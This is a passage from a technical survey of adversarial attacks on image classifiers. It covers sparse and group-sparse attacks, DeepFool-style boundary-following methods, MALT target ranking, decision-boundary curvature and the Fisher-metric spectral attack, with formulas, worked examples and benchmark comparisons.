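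A larger step solves the problem here. With $\eta = 1$, A reaches its limit in the first iteration, the second iteration applies the whole step to B, and the projection swaps A for B. In a real image, thousands of values share the step. Croce and Hein used $\eta = 30000/255$, about 118, when they trained networks against PGD0. That averages 0.038 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, although an uneven gradient moves some values much further.

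PGD0 was fast for its time, taking 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 20 iterations and ten restarts. CornerSearch, a black-box attack from the same paper, took 3.6 seconds. It tries every one-pixel change and then samples combinations of the most effective ones. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 10 pixels, robust accuracy was 7.0% under PGD0 and 2.2% under CornerSearch.

The gap was far wider on a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. When allowed to change 15 pixels, PGD0 left 60.0% of the 500 test images correctly classified, and CornerSearch left none.

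### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed values

As a minimum-norm attack, σ-zero has no fixed $k$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. Each term of the sum is close to 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, so the sum approximates the $\ell_0$ norm. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09.

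Unlike the true count, this function has a useful gradient. Its pull towards zero is strongest for changes of about 0.018 and some 1,300 times weaker for a change of 0.5. The penalty therefore removes small changes and barely affects large ones, whereas a penalty on squared changes would pull hardest on the large ones.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, cut off at zero, plus 1 while the classifier is still right. Once the classifier errs, the loss is zero and only the penalty acts. The attack then shrinks the perturbation until the correct label returns, at which point the loss takes over again. Each iteration has five steps:

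1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move $\delta$ against this gradient by a step size $\eta$, and clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every entry of $\delta$ smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero.
4. Reduce $\eta$, which starts at 1 and follows a cosine curve down.
5. If the classifier errs, raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ and save the perturbation if it is the sparsest so far. Otherwise lower $\tau$ by the same amount.

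The threshold $\tau$ starts at 0.3, and an unchanged value has to exceed it in a single step. This is similar to the difficulty with B in PGD0, except that the number of changed values isn't fixed, so a new one doesn't have to displace another. Late in the run, when $\eta$ is smaller than $\tau$, no new value can enter, and the attack can only adjust or drop the values it has already changed.

Step 3 is essential because the smooth penalty alone leaves many tiny nonzero changes. In *σ-zero*'s ablation on CIFAR-10, the median number of changed values was more than 3,000 without the thresholding and 32 with the full attack.

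The same paper compares σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, giving each gradient attack 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000. The table shows success rates in percent (one minus robust accuracy), so a higher rate means a stronger attack.

| Network | Budget in colour values | σ-zero | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 24 | 77.1 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 72.5 | 38.2 |
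| CIFAR-10, trained against $\ell_1$ | 50 | 82.7 | 75.9 | 84.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 100 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 69.1 | – |

These budgets limit the number of colour values changed, not the number of pixels. sPGD's usual mask is designed for pixel budgets, where changing all three channels of a pixel uses no more of the budget than changing one. σ-zero penalises each changed channel separately, so its objective doesn't encourage these extra changes. The table is good evidence for σ-zero when the budget counts colour values, but it doesn't establish which attack is stronger under a pixel budget. The runs were also only a tenth as long as a full sPGD evaluation.

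The σ-zero paper presents the attack as needing no tuning, and the defaults work on most of the networks it tests. But on a CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and colleagues trained against few-pixel perturbations, the defaults succeed only 15.9% of the time at a budget of 50 values. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 and the initial threshold to 0.1 raises the success rate to 85.1%. With $\sigma = 1$, even a change of 0.5 counts as only 0.2 of a changed value, so the penalty is much closer to a squared one. Tests of networks built to resist sparse attacks should therefore include more than one value of $\sigma$.

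### ℓ1-APGD: a budget for total change

An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total size of the changes but not their number. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, noticed that earlier $\ell_1$ PGD attacks wasted part of this budget because they projected onto the $\ell_1$ ball and only then clipped the image to the valid colour range.

Suppose two colour values start at 0.9 and 0.5, a gradient step raises them by 0.8 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.4. Projecting onto the $\ell_1$ ball subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.4 and 0. The first value has room for only 0.1, so clipping cuts the total to 0.1 and wastes three quarters of the budget. $\ell_1$-APGD applies both limits together. It finds the amount $\lambda$ for which

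$$\sum_i \max\left\{0,\; \min\left(|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\; \gamma_i\right)\right\} = \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the image after the step, $\gamma_i$ is the room that value $i$ has in the direction of its change, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. (If the clipped changes already fit within the budget, $\lambda$ is zero.) In the example $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the changes become 0.1 and 0.3, which use the whole budget. The calculation takes about as long as the ordinary projection.

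The colour range also affects the best direction for a step. In the $\ell_1$ ball alone, the steepest step uses the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient. This is impossible at the usual budget of 12, since no value can move by more than 1. The best step pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the value with the next largest, until the budget runs out. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, so the step changes about 25 values.

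$\ell_1$-APGD starts much less sparsely, updating a fifth of all values at once. After every 4% of its iterations, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and then updates two thirds of that number at each step. It can also spend the first 60% of its iterations in larger balls, with three and then two times the budget, before switching to the real one. In tests with 100 iterations on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, this version reduced robust accuracy more than every rival attack on 11 of the networks. The exception was a defence with misleading gradients, where a black-box attack did far better.

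The updates in $\ell_1$-APGD become sparser as the run goes on, but the attack doesn't limit the number of changed pixels. Its $\ell_1$ budget also excludes many perturbations that change few pixels. Turning a black pixel white adds 3 to the $\ell_1$ norm, so a budget of 12 allows only four such changes, while an attacker who can change 20 pixels could make 20. Robust accuracy under $\ell_1$-APGD is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy at a pixel budget.

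The number of changed pixels also depends on the algorithm that searches the ball. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared $\ell_1$-APGD with Auto-Frank-Wolfe. In each iteration, a Frank-Wolfe attack finds the point in the allowed set that lies furthest along the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. The set is convex, so the attack stays inside it without projection. Auto-Frank-Wolfe requires a norm with $p$ above 1, so the comparison used $p = 1.01$ to approximate $\ell_1$.

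They attacked nine architectures on four datasets and made the perturbations comparable by setting each budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. On most models, $\ell_1$-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe, both before and after adversarial training. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, which contradicts the rest of its discussion. Adversarial training made both attacks less sparse. On the transformer networks, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change almost the whole image after this training.

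Before adversarial training, $\ell_1$-APGD concentrated its perturbations more on the image's main object, but this difference largely disappeared after training. An attack can thus concentrate its changes on the object and still change more pixels.

The Frank-Wolfe step may be sparse partly because it strongly favours the values with the largest gradients. At $p = 1.01$, the best point moves each value in proportion to the hundredth power of its gradient, up to the limits of the colour range. A value whose gradient is 10% smaller than another's moves nearly 40,000 times less. If the gradient is 20% smaller, the move is so small that single-precision arithmetic usually rounds it away. The experiment varies the algorithm and the norm together, so it can't separate their effects, but Duhme and colleagues also conclude that the norm alone does not explain the difference.

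### GSE and ATOS: changed pixels in groups

sPGD can attack with patches, but the evaluator has to choose their shape in advance. GSE and ATOS let the shape emerge during the attack.

GSE, which Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, introduced, works in two phases. The first chooses the pixels by minimising

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \sum_i \lambda_i \sqrt{|\delta_i|},$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The square root makes the first small change to a value expensive and further changes cheaper, which favours a few large changes. After each gradient step, the attack solves the penalty part exactly, and this sets small changes to zero.

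The grouping comes from the weights $\lambda_i$. After each iteration, GSE marks the changed pixels and blurs the resulting mask. Where the blurred value $M$ is above zero, it divides the pixel's weight by $1 + M$, and everywhere else it divides by a constant $q$ of at most 1. With $M = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, a weight of 1 falls to 0.67 near a changed pixel and rises to 1.25 far from one. Over the iterations, the penalty for extending an existing group becomes smaller than the penalty for starting a new one.

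The second phase changes only the pixels whose weights have fallen below their starting value. It drops the square-root penalty and minimises $L(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \mu\|\delta\|_2$, which keeps the changes faint.

In untargeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, GSE changed an average of 42 pixels per image, in 1.7 connected clusters. StrAttack, an earlier group attack, changed 118 pixels in 7.5 clusters. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, GSE changed 1,629 pixels in 8.4 clusters, and StrAttack changed 7,265 in 15.3. Both attacks succeeded on every image. GSE was about five to seven times faster, taking 0.13 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 3.2 seconds per ImageNet image.

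GSE's lead is smaller in targeted attacks. Sadiku and colleagues also count the small overlapping patches that a perturbation touches. In the average targeted case, GSE touched 51% fewer patches than the best rival on CIFAR-10, 38% fewer on an ImageNet transformer and 20% fewer on the ResNet-50. For ImageNet, their abstract reports only the transformer result.

GSE still succeeded on 98.5% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but it changed 14,246 pixels on average, nearly nine times as many as on the undefended network. A success rate near 100% is weak evidence of a strong sparse attack when there is no limit on how many pixels the attack can change.

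ATOS, short for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity, builds the grouping into the penalty. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the cross-entropy towards a target label plus two weighted penalties. One is a smooth version of the largest single change, which limits how visible the perturbation is. The other counts the groups that contain a change:

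$$r_s(\delta) = \sum_{b}\left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in b}\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

A group $b$ adds almost nothing to the sum when all its values are near zero, and almost 1 when any of them is well above $\sigma$. The type of attack depends on how the groups are defined. If each group is a single colour value, the sum approximates the $\ell_0$ norm much as σ-zero does, and if each group is a pixel's three channels, the sum counts pixels.

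To produce connected areas of change, ATOS uses overlapping square windows. On CIFAR-10 these are 4 by 4 and slide one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels activates 32 windows, but changing two side-by-side pixels activates only 20 because they share 12. The second pixel therefore adds much less to the sparsity penalty when it is next to the first.

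ATOS starts with a $\sigma$ large enough to make the penalty convex, then reduces it in stages, usually by half, with 200 iterations per stage. It then rounds the image to the 256 standard colour levels, which removes any remaining tiny changes. If the rounded image doesn't fool the classifier, ATOS gives the cross-entropy more weight and starts again.

Heshmati and colleagues report 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the restarts make that easier to reach, so their pixel counts are more informative. In its pixel mode, ATOS changed fewer pixels than PGD0 and GSA-SCAD, an attack that limits single colour values. The only exceptions were in the hardest targeted tests on an ImageNet ResNet-152, where GSA-SCAD did not always succeed. Since PGD0 is easy to beat, these results don't show whether ATOS would do better than sPGD or σ-zero.

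### What decides the choice

sPGD is the best fit for testing a claim such as "robust to any 20 changed pixels", because it takes the pixel budget directly and uses all three channels of every pixel it selects. σ-zero can serve as a second attack if the evaluator counts the changed pixels in each result and discards results that exceed the budget. Any remaining success is valid, even though σ-zero minimises a different count.

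σ-zero is the faster choice for a curve over many budgets, because one full run covers them all. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network in the table, that run took 0.73 seconds per image. sPGD has to be run separately for each budget and took 0.41 seconds at a budget of 24 values, although runs at larger budgets usually finish sooner. PGD0 took 0.78 seconds for a single budget and had the lowest success rate, so there is little reason to prefer it now, except to reproduce older results.

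For grouped changes, the choice of attack depends on whether the evaluator knows the shape. sPGD suits a sticker of known size because it can hold the number of patches fixed. GSE and ATOS are better for finding which connected regions a network is vulnerable in, but neither lets the evaluator set a maximum number of pixels. GSE's computation is easier to plan for, since its published tests used 200 iterations in total, as many as ATOS uses in a single stage. The computation for the ATOS penalty also grows with the square of the ratio of window width to stride. The 16 by 16 windows with a stride of 2 that the ATOS paper uses on ImageNet therefore need about four times as much computation per pixel as its windows on CIFAR-10.

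## Attacks that follow the decision boundary

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) estimates where the decision boundary lies, whereas PGD increases the loss and σ-zero balances the loss against a penalty. If the boundary near an image were flat, the scores and gradients at that image would be enough to calculate the nearest misclassified point in one step. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, takes that step, and repeats the calculation from the new point. SparseFool, FAB, SuperDeepFool and MALT build on the same idea.

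### The DeepFool step

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose sign decides the class. The boundary $f(x) = 0$ is a flat surface perpendicular to $w$. A perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w \cdot r$, which is at most $\|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$ in size. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, and only one perturbation is that short:

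$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.1, and let $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -1.7$. The score is 0.5 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 0.1 away. The step $-0.02 \times (3, 4) = (-0.06, -0.08)$ takes the image to (0.54, 0.02), where the score is zero.

For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$. The step then reaches the zero of a linear approximation of $f$, which is usually not quite the zero of $f$, so the attack recomputes the gradient and steps again until the label changes. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that this typically takes fewer than four iterations on modern image classifiers.

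With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current one. If $\ell$ is the current class and $j$ a wrong one, the difference between their scores takes the place of $f$, and the estimated distance is

$$d_j = \frac{f_\ell(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_\ell(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

DeepFool steps towards the class with the smallest $d_j$ and chooses again at the next step. The chosen class need not have the second-highest score. Suppose a network scores an image 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 3 for truck, and the gradient differences have length 2 for dog and 10 for truck. The dog boundary is about 0.5 away and the truck boundary about 0.2, because the gap between the cat and truck scores closes five times as fast as the gap between cat and dog.

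### SparseFool: a sparse step inside the colour range

A DeepFool step changes every value with a non-zero gradient. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the smallest step to the boundary changes only the value with the largest weight. In the two-pixel example, that means lowering the second pixel by 0.5/4 = 0.125. The DeepFool step has a larger $\ell_1$ size, 0.14.

But the second pixel starts at 0.1 and can't go below zero, so clipping it leaves the score at 0.1 and the classifier is still right. *SparseFool*, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, reports that clipping causes the same failure in the $\ell_1$ version of DeepFool on real images. Without clipping, the attack fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. After clipping, the success rate was 13%. Clipping at each iteration did not help either.

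SparseFool respects the colour range while it builds the step. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Run ordinary DeepFool from the current image to find a nearby boundary point $x_B$.
2. At $x_B$, compute the gradient of the new class's score minus that of the current class's score. This vector $w$ defines a flat boundary through $x_B$.
3. Move the value with the largest $|w_j|$ as far as the flat boundary requires or the colour range allows. If that isn't enough, continue with the next-largest.
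4. If the classifier still gives the original label, start again from the new image.

In the example, SparseFool lowers the second pixel to 0 and then the first by 0.033. The total change of 0.133 is the smallest possible, but the solution isn't the sparsest, since lowering the first pixel alone by 0.167 would also reach the boundary.

Because real boundaries curve, the third step often ends before the image is misclassified. SparseFool can compensate by aiming past $x_B$, at $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$ with $\lambda$ of at least 1. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack succeed faster and more often but changes more pixels. Modas and colleagues set it to 1 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10.

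The SparseFool paper compares its attack with JSMA, which ranks pixels by a saliency score, and with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search. The one-pixel attack was rerun with more and more pixels until it succeeded. The table shows the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image on undefended networks.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
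| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.28 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.73 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was faster than the one-pixel attack but changed six to seven times as many pixels (11 to 13, compared with about two). The one-pixel attack was so slow that it was tested on only 100 images. JSMA was at a disadvantage because it targeted a random class, while SparseFool could target the nearest one.

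On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled each of four networks on all 4,000 images, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and taking 5 to 10 seconds per image. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 fooled the networks on only 10% to 18% of images, so the choice of pixels matters.

SparseFool can also limit how far each value moves, which makes the changes fainter. In the two example images from Modas and colleagues, tightening the limit from the full range of 255 colour levels to 30 raised the share of changed pixels about fivefold, to roughly 1%, and a limit of 10 levels raised it to between 3% and 4%. The fivefold rise conflicts with their description of the number of changed pixels as almost constant once the limit exceeds about 25 levels.

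Finally, they attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The median share of changed pixels nearly doubled, from 1.27% (13 pixels) to 2.44% (25 pixels), though they call this change slight. The average time fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds.

### FAB and SuperDeepFool: correcting the length and the angle

The shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. DeepFool guarantees neither property. It stops at the first misclassified point, which may lie some way past the boundary. Each step is the shortest from its own starting point, but the sum of several steps need not be the shortest from the original image.

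Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how far DeepFool perturbations overshoot the decision boundary and how close they are to perpendicular to it. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, most perturbations could be shortened to about 90% of their length and still fool the classifier. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary was 0.14, where 1 would mean they were perfectly aligned. On LeNet, a much simpler network, it was 0.89.

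FAB ("fast adaptive boundary") keeps DeepFool's linear estimate of the boundary but uses more elaborate projections to stay close to the boundary while it shrinks the perturbation. A final search along the line back to the original image removes any overshoot. FAB doesn't require tuning a weight between perturbation size and misclassification, but it computes many more gradients than DeepFool.

SuperDeepFool adds one projection to DeepFool. Let $x_0$ be the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the point where DeepFool stops, and $w$ the gradient of the score difference at $\tilde{x}$. The new point is

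$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

If the boundary were flat and passed through $\tilde{x}$, the projection would be the point on it nearest to the original image. When the projection lands back in the original class, DeepFool runs again from there. A final line search can remove the remaining overshoot.

In a two-pixel example, both pixels start at 0.1 and change by $u$ and $v$. The score is $1 - u - 0.5v - v^2$, which is positive for the correct class. The gradient at the start is (−1, −0.5), and DeepFool steps to $u = 0.8$, $v = 0.4$. The score there is −0.16, so the attack stops with a perturbation of length 0.894. The gradient at this point is (−1, −1.3), so changing the second pixel now affects the score more than changing the first. Projecting the perturbation onto this gradient's direction gives $u = 0.491$, $v = 0.638$, with length 0.805. The classifier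 still errs, and a line search shortens the perturbation to 0.694, close to the true minimum of about 0.690. Without the projection, a line search would have shortened DeepFool's perturbation only to 0.784.

The next table shows the median $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
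| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

SuperDeepFool improves on FAB mostly by needing less computation. It doesn't always find the smallest perturbation. On the MNIST network, an attack called ALMA found a smaller median perturbation of 1.26, although it took 1,000 gradient computations.

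SuperDeepFool can also speed up fixed-budget tests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used it to replace the targeted version of PGD in AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this cut gradient computations by between 23% and 65%. Changes in robust accuracy ranged from a drop of 4.2 points to a rise of 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two attacks disagree on only a few images in 1,000. Running SuperDeepFool before the four attacks is safer because it keeps all of them, and it still made the sequence up to twice as fast.

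### MALT: choosing which class to aim at

AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes and ImageNet has 999. As the truck example shows, the nearest boundary may belong to a class with a low score.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by the DeepFool distance $d_j$ instead. DeepFool recalculates this distance at every step, whereas MALT calculates it once, at the original image. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, computes $d_j$ for each, and runs APGD, a parameter-free version of PGD, against the nine nearest. (The paper prints the score difference with the opposite sign, so the class to attack first is the one whose value is closest to zero.)

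A single calculation is enough only if the ranking still holds at the distance where adversarial examples lie. MALT stands for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting", where "mesoscopic" refers to that medium distance. A network with ReLU activation is exactly linear very close to an image but nothing like linear far away.

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine adversarially trained networks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On the four CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT, or at most seven extra errors per network on 10,000 test images. On the five ImageNet networks, it was 0.02 to 0.06 points lower, or one to three of 5,000 images. The researchers report that MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. Random variation between APGD runs can change the CIFAR-100 results, so they counted an extra error there only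 if the attack succeeded with a target class outside the nine highest-scoring ones.

MALT's practical advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It was 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and about five times as fast on ImageNet. In the worst case, MALT needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. But 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes go to Square, a black-box attack, and AutoAttack's targeted APGD runs need only 1,800. So MALT saves time by leaving out the other attacks, and its better targeting lets it do so without missing errors on these networks.

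Leaving out Square is risky on an unfamiliar defence, because gradient masking may make APGD miss errors that Square would find. The nine networks in the comparison all came from a public benchmark of established defences, so the results don't establish that MALT would be as reliable elsewhere.

The ranking seems to work well. In one ImageNet example, the successful class had only the 52nd-highest score. Computing $d_j$ for all 1,000 classes instead of 100 left the robust accuracy of a Swin-L network unchanged at 59.84%. However, a strong attack is still needed once the targets are chosen. When Melamed and colleagues used MALT's targets with FAB instead of APGD, robust accuracy on that network was 60.64%, a weaker result than AutoAttack's 59.90%.

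There may be room for improvement, because $d_j$ is an $\ell_2$ distance and the tests used $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For a linear classifier, the distance that matches an $\ell_\infty$ budget is the score gap divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference.

### How flat the boundary is

To test near-linearity, Melamed and colleagues moved away from each image $x_0$ by a vector $v$ and measured the relative change in the gradient:

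$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x_0) - \nabla N(x_0 + v)\|}{\|\nabla N(x_0)\|},$$

where $N$ is the network. A linear network gives zero. On one robust network each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, $\alpha$ stayed very small in random directions but grew larger in adversarial ones, as small deviations added up. Its average in adversarial directions was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. This is encouraging but weaker than their formal definition, under which $\alpha$ should shrink towards zero as the number of input values grows.

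Melamed and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a two-layer network whose training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. In this network, the gradient changes little relative to its size when the input moves a moderate distance perpendicular to the subspace. The proof assumes a smooth activation and training that adjusts only the first layer, so it doesn't cover the deep networks in the experiments. The linearity assumption also seems least reliable on the images where MALT has the most to offer. In one example that AutoAttack missed, the scores followed a visibly less linear path, and they suspect that this is true of hard images in general.

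Curvature measures the shape of the boundary directly. At any point, a surface's principal curvatures describe how sharply it bends in different directions. They are all $1/r$ on a sphere of radius $r$ and all zero on a flat surface.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured these values for two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. They searched for the closest error to each test image, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The adversarially trained network had the flatter boundary, both at the resulting boundary points and between pairs of ordinary test images. A smaller test on a much larger architecture gave similar results.

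Even so, every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures, and the boundary curved much more along directions that led to nearby errors than along random ones. Measuring along random directions therefore makes the boundary look flatter than it is along an attack's path, which agrees with the pattern in $\alpha$.

An attack also has many routes to the boundary. With ordinary training, a perturbation of length 0.25 left only 1.9% of images correctly classified along the closest direction, and still only 10.5% along the tenth. After adversarial training, a perturbation four times as long left 36.3% along the closest direction and 73.6% along the tenth. (The abstract states that adversarial training reduces the distance to the boundary, but these figures and the main text show an increase.)

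Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training usually increases the variety of wrong classes around an image. If the same holds on datasets with hundreds of classes, the choice of target class matters more on robust networks, which makes a ranking such as MALT's more useful.

Paiton and colleagues tested two published curvature formulas on spheres, where the right answer is known, and both gave errors, which casts some doubt on older curvature figures. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis was off by an average of 24 on a circle of radius 1, whose curvature is 1. The other formula, by Poole and colleagues, was much more accurate, and its errors are exactly what one spurious zero among otherwise correct values would produce. Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier studies may still have computed the right values for their own cases.

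### Why a flatter boundary can be further away

The estimated distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the length of the gradient. A smaller gradient therefore puts the boundary further away, whatever its shape. Curvature determines how far to trust that estimate. Over a step of length $d$, the linear prediction changes the score by up to $\|\nabla f\|\, d$, while the error of the prediction is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} H d^2$. Here $H$ bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, along the step. As a share of the predicted change, the error is at most

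$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} H d^2}{\|\nabla f\|\, d} = \frac{1}{2}\, C d, \qquad C = \frac{H}{\|\nabla f\|}.$$

A step to a more distant boundary can be more accurate than a step to a close one if $C$ falls by a larger factor than $d$ rises. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured average gradients and Hessians for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and two adversarially trained ones, one trained on perturbations from DDN (another minimum-norm attack) and the other on perturbations from SuperDeepFool. The table combines their measurements with the median distances SuperDeepFool found. The last column is a rough calculation from these averages and assumes that the undefended figures refer to the same kind of network.

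| Network | Gradient length | Hessian norm | $C$ | Median distance $d$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}Cd$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 9.54 | 600 | 74.0 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Trained on DDN | 0.91 | 2.86 | 4.32 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Trained on SuperDeepFool | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 1.01 | 0.8 |

From the first row to the last, the distance to the boundary grows about 11-fold, but $C$ falls by a factor of 45, so the relative error bound drops to a quarter. The bound assumes the step follows the most sharply curved direction, so most steps will have a smaller error.

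DeepFool's results fit this account. Its median perturbation was 3.4 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on the undefended ImageNet network, but only 1.7 times as long on the adversarially trained one. DeepFool's uncorrected linear steps came closer to the shortest known perturbation on the adversarially trained network, where the boundary is farther away.

Sparse attacks benefit less because they leave the region where the boundary is nearly flat. The boundary of the undefended ResNet-50 lay within 0.25 of almost every image, and changing a single pixel can move an image about seven times as far. SparseFool approximates the boundary as flat around a nearby point, then moves the image much further by changing a few values, so Modas and colleagues had to repeat the step. On an adversarially trained network, the boundary is flatter, and the distance to the nearby point is closer to the distance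 SparseFool moves the image. This may explain why SparseFool took less than half the time on the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-18, even though it had to change nearly twice as many pixels.

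## Attacks that use a different measure of distance, and what GAP refers to

DeepFool and its successors search for the boundary point that is nearest in pixel values. But two changes of the same size can affect a network's output very differently, so some attacks measure distance in the output probabilities or the network's internal features instead. Most of them use the new distance only to choose a direction, and still limit the perturbation's $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. None of the tests below limited how many pixels the attack could change.

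### Measuring a change by its effect on the output

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the output probabilities before and after a perturbation:

$$D(\delta) = \sum_c p_c(x) \log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x+\delta)}.$$

It is zero when the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. Its minimum is therefore at $\delta = 0$, where its gradient vanishes, and for small perturbations only the second-order term matters:

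$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T G\, \delta, \qquad G = \sum_c p_c(x)\, g_c\, g_c^T, \qquad g_c = \nabla_x\left(-\log p_c(x)\right).$$

$G$ is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column for each colour value. The Fisher information metric gives a perturbation $\delta$ the length $\sqrt{\delta^T G \delta}$, so $\delta$ is long if it changes the output probabilities a lot, whatever its size in pixel values.

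Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use this metric in their one-step spectral attack. Among all perturbations of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the attack looks for the one that maximises $\delta^T G \delta$. At the maximum, the gradient of this expression, $2G\delta$, must be a multiple of the constraint's gradient, $2\delta$, which gives

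$$G\delta = \lambda\delta.$$

The solution is therefore an eigenvector of $G$. Its value is $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, so the best choice is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Since $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same value, the attack uses whichever raises the loss.

For example, take an image with two pixels and a network with three classes, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first class is correct, and its score is constant. The second class's score rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel, and the third's by 4 per unit of the second pixel. The matrix is then

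$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.12 \\ -0.12 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 1.45 and 0.20. The leading eigenvector is about (−0.10, 1.00), while the loss gradient points along (0.6, 0.8). A step along the eigenvector has to be 0.45 long to make the network err, almost exactly the minimum. A step along the gradient has to be 0.56 long, because part of it goes into raising the second class's score.

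This advantage disappears with only two classes, because the vectors $g_1$ and $g_2$ lie on the same line and the leading eigenvector is the direction of the ordinary gradient.

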